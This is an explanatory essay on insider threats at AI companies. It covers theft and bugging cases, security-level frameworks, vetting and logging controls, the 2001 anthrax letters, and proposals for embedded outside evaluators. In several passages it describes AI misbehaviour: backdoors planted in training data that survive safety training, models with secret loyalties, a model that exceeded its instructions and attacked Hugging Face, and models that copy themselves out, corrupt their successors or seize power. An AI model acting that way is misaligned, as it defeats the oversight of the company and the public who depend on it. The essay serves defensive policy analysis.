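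The theft convictions stand, though Ding is appealing (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison. His lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding*, the judge thought the standard range of zero to six months did not fully reflect how serious the theft was. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine (Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*). In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

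A prison sentence of under a year may not deter an engineer who hopes to found a large company with what he steals, and one who plans to leave the country may not expect to serve it. Companies therefore have more to gain from catching the copying early than from prosecution.

### Abdulrahman Alfozan

The allegations against Alfozan, a Saudi national who joined OpenAI in July 2025, are unproven. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found an audio recorder in an executive conference room around 30 September 2026, and the company concluded that someone had installed it two days earlier. Security cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to attend meetings there. The FBI arrested him on 9 October.

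He faces one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. A judge set his trial for 20 January 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage or stealing trade secrets.

At a hearing in November, a prosecutor said that investigators had found 540 recordings on one of Alfozan's devices, including dozens of OpenAI meetings. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, citing the *Financial Times*, puts the total at more than 160 hours and reports that at least one recording captured a meeting with a foreign government. Prosecutors also say that he photographed a confidential document about a deal with another company. The recorded meetings took place over about three weeks in September. If those dates are right, someone was recording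 OpenAI's meetings well before the company thinks the device was installed.

Prosecutors say Alfozan also used an internal AI tool to look for information on OpenAI's dealings with the Saudi communications ministry and with Humain, a state-backed Saudi AI company. He allegedly exchanged frequent messages with a member of the Saudi royal family who tried to recruit him for an AI project. Prosecutors wrote in a filing, quoted in The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, that he might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both.

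His lawyers deny that he was spying. They have described him as an overly curious tinkerer with no worse intentions, and say the government has produced no evidence that he acted for Saudi intelligence. OpenAI found no sign of improper access to model weights, source code or customer data, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*.

The prosecutors' statements give the defence some support. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports that in November they acknowledged knowing of no evidence of spying, trade-secret theft or work for a foreign government. A week later, one of them told the court that investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer. Judge Alex Tse said there was "no spy story" for the moment and released him on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. KQED's *Federal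 Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that prosecutors asked on 25 November to have him returned to custody, and that a hearing was set for 3 December.

Saudi officials have recruited staff at an American technology company before. In 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of spying for officials who wanted to unmask their critics. That explains why investigators took the Saudi contacts seriously, but it is not evidence of what Alfozan intended.

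A routine check of the room found the recorder. The engineer's questions to the internal AI tool are now part of the prosecution's case, but no report indicates that anyone worried about them at the time. This is understandable, since an engineer might have an innocent reason to ask about a visiting minister, particularly if he was the company's only Saudi employee.

### Warnings from OpenAI's own staff

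Several former OpenAI employees were not surprised by the recorder, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. Five people told Reuters that staff had been warning the company's leaders and board about security since before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Their main complaint was that too many people had access to too much information. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could read the technical details of projects unrelated to their own work. Much of the research documentation was on GitHub and Slack.

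The repository's size and disorder may once have offered some protection, because an intruder would have struggled to find anything in it, but AI agents can now search that much material. In July the security firm Hacktron AI used one of Anthropic's models to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, and from there reached some internal systems, including the repository. Hacktron reported what it had found, and OpenAI thanked it. An outsider who takes over an employee's account gains all of that employee's access, so broad internal access makes both hacking and spying more damaging.

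In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote a memo about the danger from foreign governments, entitled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He gave it to some board members after an outsider hacked the company and took details of GPT-4. OpenAI said the hacker had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. If every employee could read details of GPT-4 there, that reply partly confirms his complaint.

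OpenAI disputes the overall account. It says that the repository does not contain model weights or critical details of its models, that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August. That is a large commitment, but it came after the Hugging Face attack and years after the first warnings.

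### RAND's five security levels

The usual yardstick for an AI company's defences comes from a 2024 report by RAND on protecting model weights. It defines five security levels by the most capable attacker that a company could probably stop:

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| **SL1** | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| **SL2** | Professionals making a moderate effort | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
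| **SL3** | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| **SL4** | Routine operations by leading cyber powers | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| **SL5** | Those powers' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

RAND's security scale does not require a company to be able to stop theft by its own staff until SL3. Several of RAND's most urgent recommendations were aimed at insiders: keeping every copy of the weights on a small number of monitored systems, reducing the number of people who can reach those systems, and running a programme to detect insider threats.

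At SL4 and SL5, the insider may be working for a government. RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes bribing or extorting an employee and getting an agent hired. A company at these levels therefore has to design its systems so that no employee, however trusted, can take the weights alone. In 2024, RAND thought companies could not reach SL5 without help from national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force has since drafted a standard for that level, which proposes stricter vetting, monitoring and access controls for more sensitive jobs.

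On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. According to Reuters' summary in Daily Sabah, the claim came from two unnamed people and Reuters could not verify it. If it is correct, a capable insider might be able to steal from either company, and a routine operation by a major intelligence service probably could.

The scale also leaves out other kinds of theft and spying, because RAND designed it for the theft of weights. Ding took documents about chips and data centres, and Alfozan allegedly recorded conversations. A company could reach SL4 for its weights and still be vulnerable to both.

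### The European code and the companies' own rules

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to include insiders among the threats they guard against. Its safety chapter calls for background checks on employees and contractors who could read or change unreleased weights, and for training in recognising and reporting insider threats. It also treats a model that tries to copy itself out of the company as a kind of insider, which no longer seems far-fetched after the summer's test incidents.

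Some companies have promised less in their frameworks. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set the security standard for models that might help someone make biological weapons. The standard covered "basic" insiders, meaning those without access to the systems that process the weights. It excluded insiders who had such access or could request it, and anyone compromised by a state. Anthropic was open about this, and a company should not promise protection it cannot deliver, but the people excluded included those best placed to take the weights.

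Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework used RAND's scale of security levels (SL). It recommended about SL2 for models that could greatly help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and SL3 or SL4 only for models that could speed up or automate AI research. Because the scale doesn't require protection against insiders until SL3, Google could have met its recommendation for the first group without being able to stop theft by its own staff.

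### Compartments and least access

Compartments divide a company's secrets so that people on one project cannot see another's. Least access means giving each employee only the files and systems their work requires, and withdrawing access when the work ends. A company can apply least access within a compartment, for example by letting members of a secret project read its results but not copy its model.

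Neither measure would have stopped Ding entirely, because his job gave him access to confidential information about Google's supercomputers. He might have taken less, since few engineers need detailed documents on the chips, the network cards and the software that coordinates them. At OpenAI, splitting up the shared repository would reduce what a curious employee or someone with a stolen password could expose. An internal AI assistant needs the same limits, or employees could use it to search documents they cannot open themselves.

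Security measures do hinder research. Machine learning grew out of universities, and its researchers expect to read one another's code and argue about one another's results. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept some of that openness to attract staff and because ideas from one team help another. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". He was describing competitive pressure, which tends to make companies postpone any measure that slows their engineers.

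Compartments can also harm safety work. Before the Hugging Face attack, different people at OpenAI saw warning signs in May, June and early July but did not put them together. Stricter compartments would have made it even harder to connect those signs. Safety researchers often need to compare several models and read training data and other teams' test transcripts. Staff also can't object to a dangerous project they don't know about.

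A company can reduce these drawbacks by using compartments mainly where few people need the material and a leak would be irreversible. Model weights, working exploits and undisclosed weaknesses in encryption fit this description. Most research code does not, so the company could rely more on logs for it. The company could also let a few safety and security reviewers see into every compartment. Those reviewers would be obvious targets for a foreign intelligence service, so the company would need to watch their accounts more closely than anyone else's.

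### Logging and approval by two people

In most industries, an access log lists who opened which file. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* argues that AI companies should also log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs, because these models can produce sensitive information that was never in a file. An engineer with access to a model without safeguards could ask it for a working exploit without opening any restricted documents.

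Logs help only if someone reviews them. Google found Ding's uploads in its own records soon after it had a reason to look, and an automatic alert for large transfers to personal accounts might have given it that reason in 2022. Alerts on questions to an AI model are harder to design, because a rule that flagged every question about where executives were meeting would flag routine questions from their assistants every day.

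Prompt logs also create a new risk because they collect dangerous answers in one place. They could also discourage employees from using the company's tools to work through a safety complaint, because the managers they are complaining about might read the logs. Security staff should therefore control the logs, keep them for a fixed period, and record who searches them and why.

Two-person approval requires a second person to agree before the system lets an engineer perform a sensitive action, such as copying a set of weights or switching off a model's safeguards. Anthropic announced in 2025 that it required this for access to weights. A foreign intelligence service would then have to recruit two employees, or deceive the second one. The method works best for rare actions, because someone who approves forty requests a day will stop reading them. It would not have affected Ding, who copied documents,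 or whoever recorded OpenAI's meetings.

### Background checks and continuous vetting

A background check before hiring confirms an applicant's identity, education and previous jobs, and looks for a criminal record. It can catch an agent with a false history. It could not have caught Ding's theft, because he began copying files in 2022, about three years after he joined Google, and his Chinese ventures began the same year. As far as public reports show, the messages and meetings that prosecutors cite against Alfozan also took place after he joined OpenAI.

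Continuous vetting repeats the checks throughout a person's employment. The US government does this for people with security clearances, using automated searches of criminal, financial and other records. A private company can't search most government databases, but it can require staff to declare outside jobs and business interests, and check public sources for any they leave out. Ding was pitching his company to investors while Google employed him, so a search of public sources might have found the company.

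Such vetting works less well on contacts that are open and lawful. The Saudi communications minister attended a round table that Alfozan hosted in San Francisco in September, according to the *Financial Times*. OpenAI was also meeting Saudi officials that month. A reviewer who knew about the round table could have asked Alfozan about it, but would have had no good reason to dismiss him. Biology has a longer record of how well screening predicts misuse in general, because the government has vetted laboratory staff for years.

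### Technology control plans

Defence contractors, chip makers and universities have combined these measures for decades in technology control plans, which are written rules on who may see export-controlled technology and under what conditions. Employers need a plan because the deemed-export rule applies to their foreign staff. BIS, the Commerce Department's export agency, looks for management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation.

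Just Security recommends that every leading AI company with foreign staff who might see controlled information adopt a plan, with vetting in proportion to the harm each person could do:

1. **Most employees** would go through a check of their immigration status and of government lists of restricted people.
2. **Those who query unreleased models or test them for weapons or hacking abilities** would also face a review of "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel, business ties, or continuing contact with a government's agents.
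3. **The few who can move raw weights or disable safeguards** would fill in a detailed questionnaire and undergo continuous vetting. The company could adapt the guidelines that the government uses for clearances, which cover foreign influence and financial trouble among other things.

Even with a plan, an employer needs a licence when someone's work involves controlled technology. Each application covers one person, and the employer must keep that person away from the work while it waits for a decision. There are licence exceptions for nationals of some partner countries, but no comparable exception for Chinese nationals. The State Department has separate, stricter rules on weapons technology, and its policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. Since nobody can be sure in advance what a model will say, a company may have to exclude these employees from tests designed to draw out weapons-related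 answers, though they could still work with the model in other ways.

### Vetting help under NSPM-11 and California's law

A private company can't easily vet staff for foreign influence by itself. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), issued in early June 2026, directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies secure their most advanced models. Under the memorandum, this can include help with vetting staff. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) go further, arguing in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington must treat the companies' security as a national responsibility instead of a private business decision.

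Government help could also ease a problem with state law. Most leading AI companies are headquartered in California. Under the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, an employer that buys a background report on someone from an outside firm must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission, and offer the person a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these duties can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company should not show a candidate its counterintelligence assessment. A spy who read the assessment would learn what the investigators had missed.

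Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation on access. Congress could also override the state's procedures for a small number of defined jobs. Either change would remove a justified protection. Background reports contain mistakes, and people can't correct a report they never see. An engineer whose name resembles one on a list could lose a career without learning why.

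Government employees who lose a clearance normally receive a written explanation, as full as secrecy allows, and can appeal. AI staff should have at least the same rights if officials influence what work they may do. Companies may also have doubts about the offer. Anthropic, which was fighting the Pentagon in court for much of 2026, might hesitate to let the Pentagon advise it on which researchers to trust.

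### Nationality or contacts and conduct

A simpler policy would be to keep foreigners away from the most advanced models. Administration officials floated this before the executive order of June 2026 and dropped it after companies objected, according to a report in The Information that Just Security cites. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic briefly had much the same effect.

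Banning foreigners would deprive American AI of many researchers. Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 had been born or educated abroad. Many of them are now citizens, so a ban would affect a smaller share, but still a large one. MacroPolo found that 38% of the researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading conferences had taken their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. China actively recruits such researchers, and some of those excluded in California would go to work for the competitors the policy was meant to hold back.

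Neither a ban on foreign staff nor a technology control plan would have restricted the defendants in the two criminal cases if it had used export law's definition of foreign, which excludes permanent residents. Ding, a Chinese national, became a permanent resident of the United States in 2021, the year before he began copying files. Alfozan, a Saudi, received his green card in 2020, according to his lawyers.

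A ban based on citizenship or place of birth would have excluded both of them, along with thousands of researchers who had done nothing wrong. It would also risk breaking federal law, which generally bars employers from rejecting permanent residents because of their citizenship. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle a government claim that its export checks had discriminated against non-citizen workers.

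Vetting by contacts and conduct is the better policy, as long as it applies to everyone with sensitive access, including Americans. The most useful signs in Ding's case were an undeclared company and large transfers to a personal account, and either would have been just as suspicious in someone born in Ohio. The method can still exclude people because of their origins, since someone who grew up in Shanghai will have more "continuing contact" with Chinese citizens than a colleague from Ohio, mostly with parents and old friends. Reviewers should give little weight to family ties alone and much more to money, undisclosed jobs and work for a foreign government.

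## The anthrax letters and misuse by trusted insiders

A jury convicted Ding of taking secrets, and prosecutors accuse Alfozan of recording them. An insider can also do harm by misusing legitimate access, without taking anything for an outsider. The best-known case in dual-use research is the anthrax letters of 2001, which the FBI traced to a scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines for the US Army.

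In September and October 2001, someone posted at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to two US senators and to media organisations in New York and Florida. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), another 10,000 people took antibiotics as a precaution, and spores contaminated 35 postal facilities and mailrooms. One sorting centre in New Jersey stayed closed for more than three years.

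The bacteria belonged to a strain called Ames, which the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, had kept since the 1980s. Investigators at first took a close interest in Steven Hatfill, who had worked there until 1999, and their interest was public by August 2002. In 2007 genetic tests led them to a single flask at the institute, labelled RMR-1029. Hatfill had never had access to the rooms that held it. Bruce Ivins had created and maintained the flask's contents. Investigators ruled out everyone else with access and found that Ivins had worked suspicious hours in the laboratory just before each mailing.

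Ivins died by suicide in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010, concluding that he had acted alone, though no court had tested the evidence.

### Doubts about the genetic evidence

At the FBI's request, a National Research Council committee reviewed the science. It concluded that the scientific evidence could not by itself establish where the anthrax came from, according to the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011). The spores in the letters shared several genetic features with those in the flask, but the same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture. An FBI team recommended experiments in 2007 to check this, but nobody did them, according to PBS's *New Report Casts Doubt on FBI Anthrax Investigation*.

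Congress's auditors were also critical. GAO's *Anthrax* (2014) found that the FBI's four contractors had generally validated their genetic tests, but that one had skipped a key step. Neither review judged whether Ivins was guilty. The Associated Press's *GAO Says FBI's Anthrax Investigation Was Flawed* (2014) reported that experts, including many of Ivins's former colleagues, still disagreed about whether he could have made and mailed the spores.

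These doubts weaken the link to one flask more than they weaken the case that an insider was involved. The committee agreed that the letters contained the Ames strain, and the Justice Department knew of no natural outbreak of it since 1981. The spores therefore almost certainly came from a laboratory's stock. If Ivins was innocent, the most likely culprit is another insider or someone an insider supplied. The committee also wanted to look further at samples from an overseas site, some of which had shown inconsistent traces of the strain.

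### Screening laboratory staff after 2001

Before the attacks, federal rules on dangerous pathogens mostly covered shipping. Laws passed in 2001 and 2002 required every laboratory holding a listed pathogen or toxin to register, and everyone with unescorted access to pass a Security Risk Assessment. Applicants provide fingerprints and answer questions about crime, drug use and mental health, and the FBI then searches its databases. The law bars people convicted of serious crimes, users of illegal drugs, suspected terrorists and anyone committed to a mental institution, among others.

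Ivins must have passed this assessment, because he kept his laboratory access for years after it became compulsory. An article on the website of Rutgers NJMS, a medical school, reports that he lost his access only in November 2007, after the FBI raided his home. Doctors had prescribed him antidepressants and antipsychotics between 2000 and 2006, but people do not fail the assessment for seeking psychiatric treatment voluntarily.

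A court-ordered panel of experts later examined Ivins's medical history and concluded that decades of mental problems should have disqualified him from holding a security clearance or handling dangerous pathogens, Lawfare reports. The Army could have learned of these problems from a psychiatrist who had seen a dangerous side of Ivins about a year before it hired him. He named her on his disclosure forms, but background investigators never interviewed her or read her records, according to CBS News.

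The obvious response was to screen people more thoroughly. Nuclear and chemical weapons programmes already screened staff through personnel reliability programmes, which may include psychological tests, medical examinations, polygraphs, drug tests and credit checks. In December 2008 the government asked its biosecurity board, which later reviewed the bird flu papers, how to improve the reliability of people working with the listed pathogens. The board considered whether all of them should go through similar screening.

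In *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009), NSABB advised against a national personnel reliability programme. It reported little evidence that such measures could identify an insider threat better than the existing checks did. Psychological tests often detect major mental illness, but the board thought it extremely difficult, if not impossible, for them to reveal malicious intent. Credit checks reveal debt, which is common among graduate students. The board also feared that intrusive screening would drive good scientists out of the field or abroad, and might isolate those who stayed.

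The board preferred engaged managers, close working relationships and a culture in which people report worrying behaviour by colleagues. The evidence for this approach was also thin, coming mostly from the opinions of people it had consulted. The officials who knew most about Ivins had not briefed the board on his record as an employee, so its advice did not draw on the case that had prompted the question.

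The court-ordered panel and the board disagree less than they seem to. Investigators failed to follow up on information Ivins himself had given them, and doing so would have required no new test. But most people with a psychiatric history never hurt anyone, and a rule that excluded all of them would also discourage scientists from seeking treatment. The government eventually took a middle course. Since 2012, institutions have had to assess and monitor the suitability of staff with access to the most dangerous agents, including anthrax, and everyone's federal assessment is now valid for three years instead of five.

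### Eighty false alarms

Screening for malicious insiders is hard because there are so few of them. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an AI company has 4,000 staff, two of whom intend serious harm. The company runs a check that catches 80% of malicious people and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. The expected results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Malicious** | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2 |
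| **Harmless** | About 80 | About 3,918 | 3,998 |

Of the 82 or so people flagged, 1.6 are malicious, so the chance that a flagged person is malicious is about 2%. Catching every malicious person would raise this only to 2.4%. Reducing false alarms would raise it much more. If the check wrongly flagged one harmless person in a thousand instead of one in fifty, the chance would be about 29%.

Probably no screening test can catch most malicious insiders without also failing many loyal employees. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) gives the example of a polygraph test for 10,000 government employees, ten of whom are spies. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the spies, 1,598 loyal employees also fail. If they set it to fail only about 40 loyal employees, eight of the spies pass.

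Screening figures are hard to interpret because nobody knows how many dangerous people applied. The council reports that the federal assessment had rejected 192 of 31,349 applications. This low rate could mean that employers had already removed unsuitable candidates, or that the assessment was too lax. Of the 58 people who appealed, 22 won, so at least some of the rejections were mistakes.

In the illustration, a flag still raises the chance that someone is malicious from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 50, which is enough to justify a discreet look at that person's records, but not a dismissal. A second check with the same accuracy would raise it to about 44% for people who failed both, but only if the checks' errors were independent. If both checks tended to wrongly flag people for a divorce or a foreign bank account, the second would add much less. Requiring two flags would also miss more malicious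 people.

Hatfill's experience shows the damage a false alarm can do. He once had almost unrestricted access to the strain used in the letters, appeared to know how someone might spread anthrax by post, and had filled several prescriptions in 2001 for an antibiotic used to treat anthrax. Each of these facts had an innocent explanation. The government later paid him a settlement worth several million dollars.

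### Controls on actions

A control on actions does not require anyone to guess who is malicious. A rule that two people must approve the removal of a model's safeguards applies equally to the two dangerous employees and the 3,998 others. Unusual actions can also cause false alarms, but these are usually easier to resolve than doubts about loyalty, because an innocent engineer can usually explain in a few minutes why she copied a file but can't prove that she will never betray her employer.

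Limiting access also makes vetting more useful. If only 40 of the 4,000 staff can switch off the safeguards, the same check will wrongly flag about one of them, and the company can investigate that person thoroughly. The odds that a flagged person is malicious stay the same, but far fewer innocent people come under suspicion.

Insider misuse is easier to detect at AI companies than at pathogen laboratories. The biosecurity board pointed out that microbes multiply, so someone can remove a tiny sample, grow more elsewhere, and leave the inventory looking correct. An employee who misuses a model on the company's servers normally leaves a record of every request. The company loses this advantage if the employee copies the weights or can edit the logs.

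Vetting is still necessary because someone has to hold the powers that the controls protect. The council also warns that a screening test can create complacency. For example, a shop that tests job applicants for honesty might switch off its cameras and then lose more to theft.

### How an insider could misuse an AI model

The simplest misuse would be for an employee to make a harmful request to a safeguards-off model, which lacks the public model's refusals and filters. Someone with unmonitored access to such a model would need much less skill to attack a former employer or a bank. Logs and access limits would deter this, particularly if the employee knew that someone outside the team read the logs.

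Tampering with training would be harder to notice. An employee could add examples that teach a model to behave normally until it sees a certain phrase, then leak data or write flawed code. In the experiment on hidden behaviour that Starace and colleagues rated, standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. It could therefore remain after the employee left the company, and every customer would receive the tampered model. A company can require a second person to approve changes to training data and keep a record of each one, but that person might miss the tampering, so the company also needs tests for hidden behaviour.

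Senior managers could do the most harm. A chief executive might use an internal model to find weaknesses in a competitor's network or to plan a campaign against a regulator. Two-person approval does little if the second approver reports to the first. Engaged leadership, the biosecurity board's preferred remedy, fails if the leader is the insider misusing the model.

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly documented case of an insider at an AI company using a model with its safeguards off to cause serious harm, or of a company's leaders using internal models to seize power, but there have been smaller incidents. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a research model. In May 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI said that an unauthorised change to the instructions of its chatbot Grok had made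 it give a set response on a political topic. Prosecutors also allege that Alfozan used an internal AI tool to look up OpenAI's dealings with Saudi Arabia.

The lack of a known serious case is only weak evidence that none has happened. The companies hold the records that would reveal one, and until this summer some of them reviewed only a sample of the transcripts from their own hacking tests.

### AI-enabled coups

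The most extreme version of insider misuse is a seizure of state power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI could let a very small group do this, even in an established democracy. They describe systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. Heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies would be best placed to use them.

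Their argument starts from the fact that even a dictator needs help. Soldiers have to obey orders and civil servants have to carry out policies, and any of them can refuse. AI could remove this check in three ways, which Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* summarises:

- **Loyal workers.** Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey them alone.
- **Secret loyalties.** Someone could train a model to serve them while it appeared to serve everyone. If that model helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on.
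- **Exclusive access.** A few people could keep the strongest abilities to themselves and use them to gain power before anyone else had a comparable system.

Davidson and his co-authors want AI companies to enforce rules against misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties, and share their most advanced systems with several independent parties. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the companies more closely, and buy critical systems from more than one supplier.

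One objection is that exclusive access may not last. Open-weight models were only months behind the leading ones on hacking tasks in 2026, and at least three American companies have models of similar strength. A company would probably need a much longer lead to overpower a state that had its own AI. But a head of state would not need to overpower the state, so the objection applies less to misuse by governments. A lead could also grow quickly if AI systems took over most AI research.

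Another objection is that a coup requires physical force. Software cannot occupy a parliament, and armies still consist mostly of people who can refuse an order, so a coup by loyal AI soldiers is a distant prospect. But secret loyalties deserve attention sooner, because a loyalty planted in an ordinary model today could spread into military systems later built from it.

The plotters would also have to trust their own models. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that they could not easily use people to check on the AI while it was seizing power for them, which would make it very easy for a misaligned model to take power for itself. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but a reckless one could either seize power or let a misaligned model seize it.

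The proposal to share advanced systems conflicts with most of the security measures that companies adopted in 2026. Giving several organisations access to a model like Mythos reduces the power of Anthropic's executives, but increases the number of people who could misuse or leak it. A reasonable compromise is to restrict access to the model but share information about it widely, because outsiders can check how a company uses its strongest system without having a copy.

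### Models that only the company uses

Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, made a related argument in a 2025 primer called *AI Behind Closed Doors*. AI companies often use their newest models internally for months before releasing them, if they release them at all, and most outside scrutiny comes at release. A company could therefore automate much of its own research with systems that regulators and the public know nothing about. Apollo warned that such a company might lose control of its models, or that its leaders might gain great power without anyone noticing.

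The test incidents of 2026 support the first half of the argument, since OpenAI never planned to release the model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a test of the finished model just before release could not have caught it. A misaligned model might also run copies of itself inside the company or try to corrupt its successor's training. Evidence for the second half is still lacking, because the models in these incidents exceeded their instructions rather than following bad ones from executives.

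Companies can object that their internal use of AI is a trade secret and that external review would slow research. They can also reasonably claim that a model used only by trained staff is less exposed to criminals than a public one. But those staff may use the model without the safeguards that apply to the public, and fewer people outside the company can notice if something goes wrong.

California's SB 53, which also sets the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, requires large AI developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they manage catastrophic risk from using their own models. They must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of that risk, normally every three months. The summaries are exempt from public records requests. Because each company reports on itself, an official would probably learn little from the summaries about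 an executive who was hiding something.

### Protection for whistleblowers

If senior managers misuse a model, employees will probably be the first to notice. They have a lot to lose by speaking up, since much of their pay is in shares. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise not to criticise the company and threatened the vested shares of those who refused.

SB 53 forbids AI developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel. They must normally brief their officers and directors on the reports every quarter, but must exclude anyone accused in a report. This exception is one of the few existing rules designed for misconduct by a company's leaders.

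The protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who happened to see a suspicious request in a log might not qualify, although California's general whistleblower law protects anyone who reports a suspected crime to the authorities. The definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow. It includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so an executive who personally directed a model to attack a rival could argue that the definition did not apply.

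The law also does not list outside evaluators among the people staff may safely tell. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the company said it dismissed them for inappropriately sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. Even if the dismissals were justified, they may discourage other employees from speaking frankly to evaluators.

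The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley and a bipartisan group of colleagues introduced in May 2025, would provide broader protection. It would cover employees and contractors throughout the industry who report legal violations or security weaknesses involving AI. Those who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement and double back pay. After the November 2026 elections, 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, saw signs that whistleblower protection might attract enough votes to override a presidential veto, but it was less sure of this than of support for tighter export controls.

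### METR's staff at Anthropic

An evaluator working inside the company can look for problems without waiting for an employee to take a risk. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised independent evaluators this kind of access. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge on 12 September and spoke of "employee-like access" to internal systems.

Anthropic has so far carried out the larger part of its pledge. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR, the non-profit that had investigated the summer's incidents, had begun receiving employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged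 material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

Other evaluators at Anthropic have fewer rights. The company plans three tiers of access, with METR in the highest and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, in the lowest. SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish.

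METR's right to publish findings about company practices is the most useful term of its arrangement with Anthropic for catching misuse by leaders. If METR's staff found that executives could use a model without safeguards and leave no record, they could publish that. But Anthropic chose METR and can presumably end the arrangement, which gives METR a reason to avoid a serious dispute. Each embedded evaluator is also another insider whose access a foreign intelligence service would want.

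### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI has done less than Altman promised. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, introduced four outside organisations, each with a defined task:

- **Apollo Research** has a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that they will examine whether models try to undermine the company's controls during training, testing and internal use, and whether anyone could detect it from the models' reasoning.
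- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. A second, broader assessment depends on the two sides agreeing its scope.
- **Transluce** will spend six weeks reviewing the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI uses.
- **Goodfire** will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

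In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff may speak freely only to people OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

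Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. This is a safeguard because readers would see a pattern of refusals, but it doesn't help an employee who wants to report a manager in confidence.

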